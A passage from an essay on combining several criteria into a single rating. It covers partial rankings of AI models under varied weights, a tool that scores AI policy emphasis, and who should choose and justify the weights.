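Pan and colleagues then ranked more pairs by letting each criterion's weight vary only between 20% and 40%. They checked the results against each person's own overall choice, leaving out cases where the person had called a tie. The last row of the table shows the results when the four weights are equal, with a disagreement rate calculated from Pan and colleagues' counts.

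| Rule | Pairs ranked | Disagreement on the pairs that this rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Weights between 20% and 40% | 80.5% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 87.8% | 13.1% |

The declared range added 2.5 percentage points, or 756 pairs. People disagreed with the rule 3.9% of the time on these pairs, which is still low but more than four times the rate for cases of dominance. On the pairs that only equal weights could settle, they disagreed about one time in eight. A full ranking would include all these pairs without showing which were contentious.

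Pan and colleagues also tried a version that let trust and safety count for up to 55%. It left 238 of the 756 added pairs unranked, because in each one the model that trailed on the other three criteria led on trust and safety. That lowered the share of ranked pairs to 79.7% and avoided 14 disagreements. Whether avoiding them justifies ranking fewer pairs depends on how much harm a wrong ranking would do.

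These disagreement rates are low partly because the rule used each person's own ratings of the criteria. The MultiPref results showed that people disagree far more often with verdicts based on other people's ratings. Leaving pairs unranked addresses disagreement about weights, but not about measurements.

### Stating the premises

Some raters publish a full set of scores and explain the value judgments behind them. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, present a tool that scores how strongly an AI bill or policy emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They say that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible, and that what matters is whether the choices are "visible, documented, and contestable". So they explain how they chose the goals, wrote the rubrics and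 assigned the weights.

Carvão and colleagues' tool scores how much an AI policy emphasises each of five goals, so readers can see what it omits and object. Carvão and colleagues mention environmental concerns and intellectual property as possible goals, but neither is among the five. A legislator worried mainly about the water that data centers use can see that the tool has no score for it. The tool measures only emphasis, so users must decide for themselves whether a policy is good.

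Adeleke and colleagues give government policy a 60% weight and state their assumption that governments are the main drivers of responsible AI. Someone who thinks that campaigners usually push governments into acting can dispute that assumption. The 10% weight for civil society is harder to dispute because they justify it both by civil society's indirect influence on policy and by the uneven data on it. They hope to raise the weight when the data improve, but a reader can't tell how much of the low weight is due to each reason.

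Stating the assumptions behind a rating helps only the people who read them, and governments largely ignored the warning that came with the Human Development Index. A range of ranks printed in the same column as the rank is harder to overlook than an explanation in an appendix.

### Someone still has to choose

Refusing to publish a single rating may only move the value judgment somewhere less visible. An employer with one vacancy has to choose between two candidates even when each is better at something. Similarly, if a tester leaves models A and B unranked, a buyer will still pick one, perhaps because a colleague has heard of it. By choosing, the buyer decides whether one model's advantage in coding is worth more than the other's in honesty, and may never write this down. People can at least find and criticise a published weight of 50%.

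Choosing case by case may lead to worse decisions. Dawes found that equal weights predicted students' later ratings better than the admissions committee's overall judgment did. People who choose this way can also favour applicants who resemble themselves, and they may treat the same application differently on different days.

The buyer can be better placed than the tester to choose the weights, because the buyer knows what the model is for. The manager of a clinic that writes to patients can say that she would give up 20 points of coding for 15 points of honesty. Her staff can ask for her reasons and tell her that she is wrong. The tester can't justify equal weights in this way, because the tester doesn't know whether a reader wants to write letters or software.

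Leaving a decision to a person helps only if someone can make that person explain it. A rejected job applicant often can't find out who made the decision or why, and an employer with 400 applicants is unlikely to give each of them a considered explanation. Legal protection can even be weaker when a person decides. For example, Germany's new bans on using certain data in credit scores don't apply directly if a bank clerk really makes the decision.

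The employer could instead name someone to write down the weights before anyone reads the applications, then use a formula to apply them. Denver's policymakers did something similar when they agreed on what a police bullet should do before ballistics experts rated any bullets. Each applicant would still get a single number, but its weights would apply to one decision and have a known author. An applicant who lost points for a career gap could ask that person why the gap counted for so much.
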